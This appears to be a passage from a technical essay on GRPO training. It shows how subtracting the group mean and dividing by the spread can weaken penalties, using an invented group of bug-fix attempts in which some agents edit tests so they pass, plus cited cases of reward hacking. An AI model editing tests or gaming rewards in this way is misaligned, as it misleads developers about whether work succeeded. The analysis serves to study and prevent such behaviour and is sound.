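A later comparison in *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates the two changes better. Two agents started from the same model and were trained with the same judge, which read only final answers. The agent trained with GRPO had a win rate of 16.4% on Open-Travel, and the one trained with round-robin win rates had 32.2%. So comparing answers helped, but it took more judge calls. For eight groups of 16, the round robin needed 960 calls and separate scoring needed 128. ArenaRL needed 240 and reached a win rate of 35.9%.

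ArenaFlow itself reached 55.4% by using more information from each verdict. The judge also names the steps that contributed most to the win, and training can give those steps up to twice the trajectory's advantage. This increase applies only when the advantage is positive, so the method can't single out bad steps in the same way. ArenaFlow also turns the champion's tactics into written advice and adds it to the prompts of later attempts.

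Both additions could make a wrong verdict do more harm. If V1 wins because its tests pass, the edit to the tests probably contributed most to the win, so it would be reinforced more than any other step in the trajectory. If V1 won the whole tournament, the advice given to later attempts might also include that edit. This is an inference from the formulas, since *ArenaFlow* doesn't measure rule violations.

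### Turning the same scores into win rates

ArenaRL changed both the judge's task and the way verdicts became rewards. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes in an experiment with a text-to-image model. When they trained the image model with GRPO on scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

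They then kept the same reward model but compared its scores pair by pair within each group of eight images, and used each image's win rate as its reward. The drift towards dark images was much weaker, but the score on their benchmark of how well images match prompts rose only slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3. Replacing the reward model with a real pairwise judge brought it to 69.5. The conversion to win rates therefore accounts for much of the reduction in reward hacking, while most of the improvement in matching prompts came with the new judge.

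A likely reason is that a win rate has a ceiling, which limits reward hacking. Once an image beats the other seven, making it even darker earns no more reward. But a win rate also has a floor, so once an image that violates a constraint has lost to the other seven, a developer can't increase the penalty for the violation.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the method tolerates mistakes by flipping each verdict with a probability of 10%, which changes nearly three of a group's 28 verdicts on average. The benchmark score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. This is encouraging for judges that make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many groups, but it provides little evidence about judges that systematically favour violators.

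Neither *ArenaRL* nor *Pref-GRPO* is about hard constraints. *ArenaRL*'s trip-planning tasks include budgets and time limits, which Zhang and colleagues call hard constraints, but the judge treats them as part of a plan's overall quality, so a plan that exceeds the budget can still win. In one example, a user asks for a weekend trip costing at most 600 yuan per person. The paper presents the trained agent's plan as a success, but its estimated total is 460 to 610 yuan, and the listed items add up to between 560 and 860.

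### A contest with a fixed total

The usual justification for GRPO assumes that each trajectory's reward depends only on that trajectory. Subtracting the group's mean reward then makes training less noisy without changing the average direction of the updates. Win rates break this assumption because the same trajectory wins more often when the others in its group are weak.

In November 2026, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what happens in such cases. They considered GRPO without division by the spread. For a trajectory y, let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward the others in its group can expect when y is among them. They proved that training on average favours trajectories with a high value of

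own(y) + α · ext(y), where α = −1 / (G − 1)

Under GRPO, α is negative (−1/7 in a group of eight), so a trajectory gains when the others' rewards fall. If the aim were to raise the group's average reward, α would be +1.

Gao and colleagues focused mainly on rewards for variety, where this is harmful. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO pushed the model towards the most common answer almost every time, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With the corrected value of α, the error fell to 0.08.

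The result is simpler for win rates. The eight win rates in a group always add up to 4, so whatever one trajectory gains, the others lose, and no change in the model can raise the group's average above 0.5. This makes ext(y) equal to a constant minus own(y), and the formula reduces to own(y) multiplied by G/(G − 1), plus a constant that has no effect. GRPO therefore favours the same trajectories as it would if it used only each one's own win rate, but its push is 8/7 as strong in a group of eight. Gao and colleagues describe this as harmless when the win rate is the only reward. Their correction would be useless here, because it would give every trajectory an advantage of zero.

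Because the average win rate is fixed, a group of eight violators has the same average as a group of eight compliant trajectories. A developer who watches the average reward during training therefore can't tell whether violations are becoming more or less common, and has to count them separately. The rewards from the rank formula have the same problem, because they also add up to 4 in every group of eight.

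The extra factor also matters if the developer subtracts a penalty p from the win rate of any trajectory that breaks the rule. Suppose only V1 broke it. Its wins are other trajectories' losses, so they leave the group's mean unchanged and count in full. The penalty lowers V1's reward by p and the group's mean by p/8, so after GRPO subtracts the mean, only seven-eighths of the penalty is left. In a group of two, only half would be left.

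## How subtracting the group mean weakens a penalty

With one violator in a group of eight, seven-eighths of the penalty is left after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. In the invented group of bug-fix attempts, three of the eight edited the tests, so only five-eighths is left. V1 and V2 end up with positive advantages, although each lost 0.5 for breaking the rule. Dividing by the group's spread, as GRPO does, doesn't change an advantage's sign, because the spread is positive.

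### When a violator's advantage is positive

Each reward is r = q − p·v, and a fraction f of the group are violators, so the mean reward is mean(q) − p·f. A violator's reward is q − p. Subtracting the mean gives

(q − p) − (mean(q) − p·f) = (q − mean(q)) − p(1 − f)

The first part, q − mean(q), is the violator's lead, or how far its task score is above the group's average. **A violator's advantage is positive whenever its lead exceeds p(1 − f).** A compliant trajectory's advantage is (q − mean(q)) + p·f, so it receives a bonus equal to the reduction in each violator's penalty.

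In the example, the mean task score is 0.6625, and V1 scores 0.3375 above it. Subtracting the group mean reduces V1's penalty from 0.5 to 0.5 × 5/8, or 0.3125, which leaves V1 with +0.025. V2 gets the same, and V3 gets −0.075. Of the attempts that left the tests alone, C3 gets −0.075, and C4 and C5 each get −0.275. Training therefore raises the probability of two attempts that edited the tests and lowers the probability of three that did not.

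As more attempts in a group break the rule, less of the penalty p counts towards the sign of a violating attempt's advantage. The part that counts is p(1 − f), where f is the fraction of attempts that broke the rule. With p at 0.5 and eight attempts, it is 0.44 if one attempt broke the rule and 0.06 if seven did.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for wrong answers. When rewards are graded, as with a judge's ratings, some failed attempts earn more than others, and a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's average. According to the paper, this is common early in training and on hard tasks, when most attempts fail. The paper proposes setting a fixed minimum for the number that GRPO subtracts.

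### How large the penalty has to be

The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group mean for five sizes of penalty.

| Penalty p | V1, V2 | V3 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.338 | +0.238 | +0.338 | −0.063 | −0.263 | −0.463 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | −0.075 | +0.525 | +0.125 | −0.075 | −0.275 |
| 0.7 | −0.100 | −0.200 | +0.600 | +0.200 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 0.9 | −0.225 | −0.325 | +0.675 | +0.275 | +0.075 | −0.125 |
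| 1.3 | −0.475 | −0.575 | +0.825 | +0.425 | +0.225 | +0.025 |

The advantages of V1 and V2 become negative once p exceeds 0.54. Between 0.54 and 0.8, V1 and V2 still rank above C4 and C5, so training discourages these two compliant attempts more strongly than it discourages V1 and V2. For all the violators to rank last, p must exceed the largest lead in task score that any violator has over any compliant attempt, which here is 0.8 (V1's 1.0 minus C4's 0.2). Even then, C4 and C5 have negative advantages until p exceeds 1.23.

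If task scores always lie between 0 and 1, a penalty p above 1 ranks violators last in every group, but it doesn't always make all their advantages negative. Suppose seven of eight attempts edit the tests. Six of them score 0.2, and the seventh scores 0.4, as does the only compliant attempt. Any positive penalty ranks the violators last. But the better violator scores 0.15 above the mean task score, and subtracting the group mean leaves only an eighth of the penalty, so its advantage stays positive until p reaches 1.2. In the worst case for a group of eight, one violator scores 1 while the other six violators and the only compliant attempt score 0, and p must exceed 7 to make every violator's advantage negative.

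If all eight attempts break the rule, the penalty lowers every reward and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels, and training reinforces the highest-scoring attempt as if there were no rule. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models trained to follow several formatting instructions at once, with the share of instructions followed as the reward. A group in which every attempt follows all the instructions can get the same advantages as a group in which every attempt follows none. The cancellation matters most for an agent that already breaks a rule habitually. If it does so in 99% of its attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain only attempts that break the rule.

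### What subtracting the mean leaves unchanged

The weakened penalty doesn't seem to be a flaw in GRPO itself, because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the gap between any two trajectories. V1 is 0.1 below C2 both before and after the subtraction.

The update uses only these gaps. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that, without the division by the spread, GRPO's update is an average over all the pairs in a group. Each pair moves the model towards the trajectory with the higher reward and away from the other, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. The gap includes the whole penalty if only one of the two trajectories broke the rule, but the penalty cancels if both did. In the example, 15 of the 28 pairs contain one violator and one compliant attempt, but only seven would if the group had seven violators.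 The penalty therefore matters less in a group full of violators because fewer pairs include it, though it stays the same size in each pair that does.

Subtracting the mean also doesn't change which behaviour the training favours on average, apart from a constant factor. To see why, let ∇log π(y) be the direction in which the model's parameters have to move to make trajectory y more likely, where π(y) is its current probability. The update multiplies this direction by the trajectory's advantage. Now suppose that training subtracts some number b from the reward, and that b doesn't depend on y. The average change in the update is

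−b · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b · Σ ∇π(y) = −b · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible trajectories, whose probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing them all up or down by the same amount has no net effect.

The group mean doesn't quite meet the condition, because it includes the trajectory's own reward. The leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, does meet it, because the model produces each attempt independently. The other rewards add up to G · mean(r) − rᵢ, and a little algebra gives

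rᵢ − (mean of the others) = G/(G − 1) · (rᵢ − mean(r))

The other seven rewards in V1's group average 0.471, so V1's leave-one-out advantage is 0.029, which is 8/7 of the 0.025 it gets when the group mean is subtracted. Every advantage in the group changes by the same factor, so a developer can compensate by adjusting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) therefore concludes that Dr. GRPO, the variant without division by the spread, is practically equivalent to training with the leave-one-out baseline. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) gives the same derivation for agents, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, recommended it partly because its updates are unbiased in this sense.

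On average, training maximises the expected task score minus the penalty p times the probability of a violation. Let Q_V be the average task score of attempts that break the rule, and Q_C the average for those that keep it. Making violations slightly more common raises the expected reward if Q_V − Q_C is greater than p and lowers it if the difference is less than p. Whether the reward rises or falls doesn't depend on how common violations already are.

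The same is true within a group if we average over its violators. Their average advantage is

(1 − f) · (mean q of violators − mean q of compliant attempts − p)

The violators in the example have a mean task score of 0.967, and the compliant attempts have a mean of 0.48. The difference of 0.487 is slightly less than the penalty, so the three violators' advantages add up to −0.025 even though two of them are positive. To the extent that the three attempts edited the tests in the same way, this group slightly discourages editing them. With a penalty of 0.45, the group would have encouraged it because the penalty would have been too small.

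A positive advantage for one violator therefore does not prove that subtracting the mean has distorted the objective. The penalty may be too small for the task, or the violator may have done better than the other violators.

Garg and colleagues accept that the group mean is right on average, but argue that a failed attempt should never get a positive advantage. Each group is a small sample, and when its mean happens to be low, every advantage in it is too high. They argue that this makes the model settle too early on behaviour it already produces often. Zhou and colleagues find that as groups get larger, the error in the update approaches that of a method which knows the true expected reward, with the extra error shrinking with the square of the group size. But larger groups only make training follow the stated objective more closely. If the developer meant the rule as a constraint, an objective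 that permits violations worth more than p is already wrong.

### Where the argument stops applying

The unbiasedness argument doesn't cover win rates, because a win rate also depends on the other attempts in the group. When the reward is q − p·v, the constant factor shrinks the task score and the penalty equally, so the trade-off between them stays the same. The results of Gao and colleagues imply that when a developer subtracts a penalty from a win rate, only the penalty shrinks, so it becomes weaker relative to the win rate.

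Han and Hu show that clipping, which limits the probability ratio of each token, can also introduce a bias. Subtracting the group mean then generally no longer gives the right average, because the equal pushes on all possible next tokens stop cancelling. The bias disappears when training updates exactly the model that wrote the attempts, since every ratio is then 1. It can appear when developers reuse a batch for several updates, or when the software that generates the attempts calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

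*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim than its title, which seems to contradict the argument. The claim covers only pass-or-fail rewards in groups that contain both passes and failures. In those groups, failures on easy tasks get too small a penalty. If a model passes 90% of the time, a failure should get an advantage of −0.9, but in groups of eight it gets about −0.79 on average. Nearly all of this difference comes from the constant factor of 7/8. Groups with equal rewards contribute nothing to the update, so leaving them out changes how much a task counts in training but doesn't reverse the direction of its updates. Yang and colleagues note that the average is correct when all groups are included.

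### Two cases from practice

*AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve Sudoku puzzles from images. A single wrong digit makes a Sudoku grid invalid, even if every other cell is correct. When the model got partial credit for correct cells, invalid grids with many correct cells could get positive advantages. In the terms used here, partial credit is a task score with no penalty for breaking the puzzle's rules, so an invalid grid gets a positive advantage whenever its score is above the group average.

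They compared this with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct grid and 0 for anything else, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Without the bonus, an invalid grid gets 0, so its reward can never be above the group's mean.

| Reward | 4×4 puzzles | 6×6 puzzles | 9×9 puzzles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 58.6% | 12.5% | 0% | 23.7% |
| All or nothing | 89.1% | 64.9% | 21.9% | 58.6% |

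The difference is large, but the 0% on 9×9 puzzles may exaggerate it. The training schedule chose puzzles from difficulty levels at which the model solved between 30% and 80%. A model that solved only 12.5% of the 6×6 puzzles may never have trained on the 9×9 ones. Partial credit also didn't make the model worse than before training, when it solved 14.5% of the puzzles overall.

However, the all-or-nothing reward provides no signal about correctness when every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a puzzle 1% of the time, it needs about 100 attempts, in groups of eight, to produce one group with both a success and a failure. This is why Li and colleagues needed the schedule.

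The other case is a penalty for long answers, which can give good answers a negative advantage. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by 1 + α · (length / average length in the group), where α sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, every answer with the top task score would keep a positive advantage. But the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if every answer is correct, some of the longer ones must fall below the mean, however small α is.

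They therefore protect only a typical good answer, one with the top task score and average length. In a short trial at the start of training, they measured how often such an answer would keep an advantage of at least zero, and chose the largest α that achieved this at least 99.9% of the time. For mathematics this was 0.33, which leaves a correct answer of average length with about 75% of its reward. They also dropped groups in which every answer got the top score. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for school students, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.1% with an average of 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. A stronger penalty, with α at 1, shortened answers further but lost much of the accuracy gain.

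A developer with a rule to enforce could use the same procedure in reverse, by measuring how often a top-scoring violator would get a positive advantage and raising p until this almost never happens. The developer would need to repeat the measurement during training, because p(1 − f) falls if violations become more common. The developer should also subtract the penalty rather than copy the division. Li and colleagues chose division because subtracting a length penalty led their model to write short answers at the expense of correct ones. But with division, an attempt with a task score of 0 loses nothing by breaking the rule.

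## How dividing by the spread changes what a penalty is worth

After subtracting the group's mean reward, GRPO divides every result in the group by the same positive number, the spread. This doesn't change which attempts are above the mean, how they rank, or how far they are from the mean relative to each other. In the invented group of eight, with a penalty of 0.5, C1 is 21 times as far above the mean as V1, both before and after the division. Within a single group, dividing by the spread therefore has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

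But training combines many groups, each with its own spread. Suppose two groups of four attempts come from different tasks. Each group has one violator with a task score of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2, and the groups differ only in their other three scores.

| | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Task scores of compliant attempts | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
| Violator's reward minus the group mean | −0.15 | −0.15 |
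| Spread of rewards | 0.364 | 0.094 |
| Violator's advantage after division | −0.41 | −1.60 |

Although the violation and the penalty are the same, training pushes almost four times as hard against the violating response in the narrow group. The same penalty therefore discourages violations less on tasks where honest attempts vary a lot in quality.

Dividing by the spread can reverse what the model learns overall. Suppose the compliant attempts in the narrow group all score 0.5, and the violator scores 0.75. After the penalty, its reward is 0.55, still slightly more than theirs. Without division, the violator's advantage is +0.04 in this group and −0.15 in the wide one. If both violators edited the tests, the two groups together discourage editing tests. With division, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.41, so together the groups encourage it. Without division, GRPO on average maximises the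 expected task score minus p times the probability of a violation. Division stops this from holding across tasks, because a small benefit from breaking the rule produces a large advantage wherever the rewards are otherwise nearly equal.

### Why a larger penalty stops helping

Because the penalty contributes to the spread of rewards, raising it also increases the number GRPO divides by, which offsets at least part of the larger penalty.

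Suppose p is so large that differences in task score hardly matter. Subtracting the mean then leaves each violator at about −p(1 − f) and each compliant attempt at about +p·f, where f is the violation share. The spread is

√( f · p²(1 − f)² + (1 − f) · p²f² ) = p · √( f(1 − f) )

Dividing by it cancels p:

violator: A → −√( (1 − f) / f )

compliant attempt: A → +√( f / (1 − f) )

Zhou and colleagues derive the same two values for pass-or-fail rewards in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*. A very large penalty turns any mixed group into a pass-or-fail test of whether each attempt followed the rule. In a group of eight, the advantages approach these values:

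| Violators in the group | Each violator | Each compliant attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 3 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 6 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

No penalty, however large, can lower the violators' average advantage below the value in the table. The push against each violator is weakest where violations are most common.

The update still favours compliance overall, because the few compliant attempts get a large positive advantage. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate the total push for pass-or-fail rewards. If k of G attempts pass, the update moves the model towards the average pass and away from the average failure, with a strength of √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, the strength is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 when one or seven attempts pass. The push towards compliance is therefore as strong with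 seven violators as with one. With seven, however, most of the push comes from reinforcing the single compliant attempt, which gets an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it did the task well.

The running example, with three violators in eight, shows how quickly the advantages approach their limits.

| Penalty p | Spread | V1, V2 | V3 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | +0.10 | −0.31 | +2.20 | +0.52 | −0.31 | −1.15 |
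| 1 | 0.34 | −0.83 | −1.13 | +2.07 | +0.91 | +0.33 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 4.61 | −1.28 | −1.30 | +0.89 | +0.80 | +0.76 | +0.71 |
| Limit | | −1.29 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowers V1's advantage from −0.83 to −1.28, and raising it to a million would lower it by only another 0.01. The increase from 1 to 10 also makes the compliant attempts' advantages almost equal. C1 passes every test and C4 passes a fifth of them, but the gap between their advantages shrinks from 2.32 to 0.17, so training reinforces the poor patch almost as strongly as the perfect one. In a group with no violators, no penalty enters the spread, and differences in task score keep their full effect.

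The first row shows a different problem. A penalty of 0.5 reduces the spread in this group from 0.34 to 0.24, because the violators have high task scores and a moderate penalty brings them closer to the rest of the group. The spread is smallest when the penalty equals the difference between the average task scores of violators and compliant attempts, which is 0.487 here. Division therefore magnifies advantages most when the penalty just offsets what violators gain by breaking the rule. Dividing by the spread raises V1's advantage from +0.025, its value after subtracting the mean, to +0.10.

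The ceiling also makes it hard to mark one rule as more serious than another. Suppose a developer subtracts 10 for editing tests and 1,000 for deleting a customer's database. If each violation occurs in its own group of eight, and task scores are equal, both violators get −2.65. If both occur in the same group, the attempt that deleted the database still gets −2.65, but the one that edited the tests gets +0.35, almost the same as the +0.38 for each of the six compliant attempts. This happens because the larger penalty pulls the group's mean far below the reward of the attempt that edited the tests.

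### Groups of two

When a group has only two attempts, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two. The spread is also half the gap, so dividing by it gives the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +0.71 and −0.71.) Only the order of the two rewards matters, as in a single verdict from a pairwise judge.

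*Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, the 2026 study of robot navigation, uses both groups of two and a very large penalty. The robot's model proposes two short paths from the same position, and a simulator runs the first four steps of each. Most reward terms have weights between 0.25 and 10, such as 3 for collisions and 10 for completing the whole task. A path that is unsafe or makes no progress loses another 100 points.

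If only one of the two paths is unsafe, the safe one gets an advantage of about +1 and the unsafe one about −1. Any smaller penalty that still put the safe path first would have produced the same advantages. If both paths are unsafe, the 100-point penalties cancel and training reinforces the path with the better ordinary score. If both are safe, a slight difference in clearance also produces advantages of +1 and −1. The group-relative part of training therefore pushes as hard for a few extra centimetres of clearance as for avoiding a crash.

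The paper's appendix states that the two advantages are roughly opposite and describes the method as pairwise. For this part of the training, the formula shows that the penalty only needs to be large enough to decide the order, and making it larger has no effect.

The training reduced collisions from 34.0 to 29.7 per 100 steps, while the success rate changed from 51.5% to 50.8%, well within the margin of error. But the robot's model was also learning from a standard PPO objective, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A second component, which scores candidate paths and picks one before the robot moves, reduced collisions much more, to 14.3 per 100 steps when used without the group-relative training.

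### Groups in which every attempt fails

Dividing by the spread also cancels the size of very small penalties. Suppose all eight attempts score 0 on the task and one breaks the rule, for a penalty of 0.01. The violator gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as with a penalty of 1,000. When task scores are equal, a penalty of any size has the greatest possible effect.

Dividing by the spread can amplify a small penalty, which may help enforce a rule, but it does the same to every other small reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly this can go. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an attempt earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. In some runs, the agent also had to predict what it would observe next. Each step then earned 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. These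 changes largely cancel over an attempt, so these rewards could never total more than 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

With this addition, a 4-billion-parameter model ended training with a success rate of 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without it. The model had learned to stay where its observations were easy to predict. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that acts to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room.

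The collapse starts in groups where every attempt fails. The task reward is then the same for all of them, so only the smaller rewards are left to compare. Let s be an attempt's prediction reward before multiplying by the coefficient λ, which was normally 0.1. If this reward accounts for most of the spread, then

A ≈ λ(s − mean(s)) / (λ · std(s)) = (s − mean(s)) / std(s)

and λ disappears. Wang tested this by training with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in the groups that failed were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the success rates ended at 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%. Making the reward ten times smaller changed almost nothing.

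Those advantages are larger than a group of four trajectories could normally produce. Wang's software calculated the mean and spread over all the steps in a group, up to 200 of them, and gave each step its own advantage. With that software, one unusual step in a pool of 200 can have an advantage of about 14, compared with a maximum of 1.5 in a pool of four. Developers who give each trajectory one reward can therefore expect smaller advantages, but the coefficient would cancel in the same way.

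The agents also lost 0.1 for every invalid action, and this penalty contributed to the same spread. If it varied more than the prediction reward, the penalty's size would cancel instead of the prediction reward's, and training would reinforce failed attempts for containing fewer invalid actions. We can't tell from the test of different coefficients which of the two caused the collapse. Wang blames the prediction reward, because agents trained with only the penalty never collapsed. This is convincing, but it also means that a penalty's effect depends on what else is in the reward. A small penalty may dominate a group of failed attempts, then have little effect after a developer adds a reward that varies more.

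A collapsed agent can look better than a healthy one to a developer who tracks only invalid actions. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for a healthy model of the same size. But the collapsed model visited an average of only 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and solved nothing.

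Wang then kept the prediction reward and removed only the division by the spread, and the success rate rose from 1.0% to 51.6%. On a larger test of 140 games, the model trained without division scored 52.9%, the collapsed model 0.7% and the model trained without the prediction reward 42.9%. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. When Wang removed the division only after a model had collapsed, its success rate stayed at zero for another 50 training steps.

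Most of these runs were not repeated with different random seeds, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between 1% and 50% is large enough to matter, and the collapse also occurred in a second run of the same setup and at two other model sizes. However, the prediction reward itself didn't help, since the model reached 52.6% without either it or division.

### Keeping the size of rewards

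Dropping the division was not originally a way to enforce rules. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed it in 2025, as part of Dr. GRPO, because division gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly. Bay and Yearick work out how much. With pass-or-fail rewards, very large groups and a success rate of u, division gives an improvement in u a weight of

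1 / √( u(1 − u) )

The weight is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 4.6 when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. Without dividing by the spread, the weight is the same at every success rate.

When a rule's penalty is very large, "success" means following the rule. Dividing by the spread then makes a fall in violations from 5% to 4% count more than twice as much as a fall from 50% to 49%. A developer who wants to eliminate the last few violations might welcome that. In groups of eight, the first fall counts only about 1.3 times as much, rather than 2.3, because at a violation rate of 5% about two-thirds of the groups contain no violations and provide no training signal about the rule.

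Removing the division also weakens updates. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), advantages shrink nearly threefold in a group of eight with one success, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A developer can compensate by raising the learning rate or dividing every group's advantages by the same fixed number.

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed number for safety reasons. It trains a planner for self-driving cars, a small model that generates a route as a sequence of half-second movements, much as a language model generates words. At each moment, the planner receives a reward between 0 and 1 for comfort, speed, progress and time to a possible collision. The sizes of the rewards reflect priorities, since an uncomfortable movement lowers the reward for that moment by at most a fifth, while hitting something or leaving the road reduces it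 to 0.

Dividing by each group's spread removes this distinction between groups. Before reinforcement learning, nearly 80% of the planner's groups contained no safety violation, so their rewards differed only slightly, mostly in things like comfort. Groups with violations had a much larger spread because some of their rewards dropped to 0. Tang and colleagues show that if a share α of the rewards drops to 0 and the rest average m, the drop adds α(1 − α)m² to the variance. Division then magnifies small differences in comfort and shrinks the differences caused by collisions, as in the wide and narrow groups above.

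Tang and colleagues still subtracted the mean but divided by 0.1 in every group. They tested the resulting planners in simulated traffic, with scores out of 100.

| Score | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
| Staying on the road | 94.64 | 96.93 | 97.32 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Progress along the route | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |
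| Overall | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |

Ordinary GRPO improved everything in the table except collision avoidance, which got slightly worse even though avoiding collisions was a top priority in the reward. With the fixed scale, the planner avoided more collisions but lost most of the improvement in progress, which is a good tradeoff if avoiding collisions is a constraint. The fixed scale also reduced the share of groups with a safety violation during training from 6.7% to 4.7%.

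The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so the one-point drop under GRPO could be noise, though the 3.45-point gain over GRPO is less likely to be. Dividing by 0.1 may also have strengthened the updates from unsafe groups in absolute terms, since their spread was probably usually larger than 0.1. But the planner performed about equally well with fixed divisors from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on a particular update strength.

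Dividing by a fixed scale instead of the spread keeps the penalty's size, but it doesn't change the sign of any advantage. A violator whose task score exceeds the group mean by more than p(1 − f) still gets a positive advantage.

### The case for dividing

Dividing by the spread can make training faster. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain this as a way of adapting the step size to each task. The expected reward, as a function of the model's parameters, curves more sharply on some tasks than on others, and a large step can overshoot where the curve is sharp. They prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards in a simplified model, the variance of the rewards limits how sharp the curve can be. Dividing by the spread therefore allows relatively larger steps on tasks where they are safe.

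Under this theory, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of improvement than the same method without dividing by the spread if the average spread is below 0.4. The highest possible spread for pass-or-fail rewards is 0.5, so the condition is easy to meet once the model solves some tasks much more often than others. The proof also assumes that learning one task doesn't interfere with learning another. Ge and colleagues found that this was nearly true at the start of training on school mathematics problems, but less so later.

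The experiments support the theory under some conditions. After 300 training steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the spread gave a lead of about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it helped when the training set was hard but made no clear difference when the model could already solve most of the problems.

Bay and Yearick found a larger benefit on hard tasks in a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, each represented by a single adjustable probability of success. After 150 steps, the success rate on the quarter of problems that started out hardest was 99% with division and 88% without it. Division should also help with a rule that the model nearly always breaks. With a large penalty, a group with one compliant attempt and seven violators has 66% of the push of an evenly split group under GRPO, compared with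 44% without division.

These arguments apply when the spread reflects one thing, such as whether the answer is right. When a reward combines task scores, penalties and bonuses, the spread may come mostly from a part the developer considers unimportant, as it did in Wang's experiments. Dividing by the spread then adjusts the step size mainly to the variation in that part.

One compromise is to divide by the spread of the whole batch, so that a penalty has the same weight in every group. In the harder 7-billion-parameter experiment by Ge and colleagues, this worked better than no division but not as well as dividing each group by its own spread. When Wang tried a method of this kind, the model with the prediction reward didn't collapse, and it reached 48.4%, against 55.2% without the reward. A very large penalty would still be a problem, because a few violators would increase the shared spread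 and weaken the updates from every other group.

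## Normalising task score and violations separately

GRPO divides by the spread of the combined reward, so the same penalty has less effect when task scores vary widely, and a large penalty increases the spread it is divided by. A developer can instead normalise the task scores and the violations separately and add the results. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues proposed this for GRPO in *MO-GRPO* (2025), and Liu, Dong and colleagues developed a very similar method in *GDPO* (2026).

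Adding first is ordinary GRPO with the reward r = q − p·v.

Normalising first takes three steps:

1. Normalise the task scores, z_q = (q − mean(q)) / std(q).
2. Normalise the violations, z_v = (v − f) / std(v), where std(v) = √( f(1 − f) ).
3. Combine them with chosen weights, A = w_q·z_q − w_v·z_v.

GDPO then also normalises the advantages across the whole batch, which doesn't change their order within a group.

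Normalising the task score and violations separately before combining them fixes one problem from the previous section, where a violator with an average task score got −0.41 in a group with widely varying scores and −1.60 in a group with similar scores. Dividing each signal by its own spread, with both weights set to 1, gives the violator −1.73 in both groups.

### The effective weight of a penalty

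To compare the procedures, we can write the result of adding first in terms of the normalised signals:

A = [std(q) / std(r)] · z_q − [p · std(v) / std(r)] · z_v

The numbers in square brackets are the effective weights. Girgis and colleagues prove the general version for any number of signals. Each signal's effective weight is its chosen weight times its own spread, divided by the combined spread. In the running group of eight, where three attempts edited the tests, the effective weights are:

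| Penalty p | Effective weight of the task score | Effective weight of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.05 |

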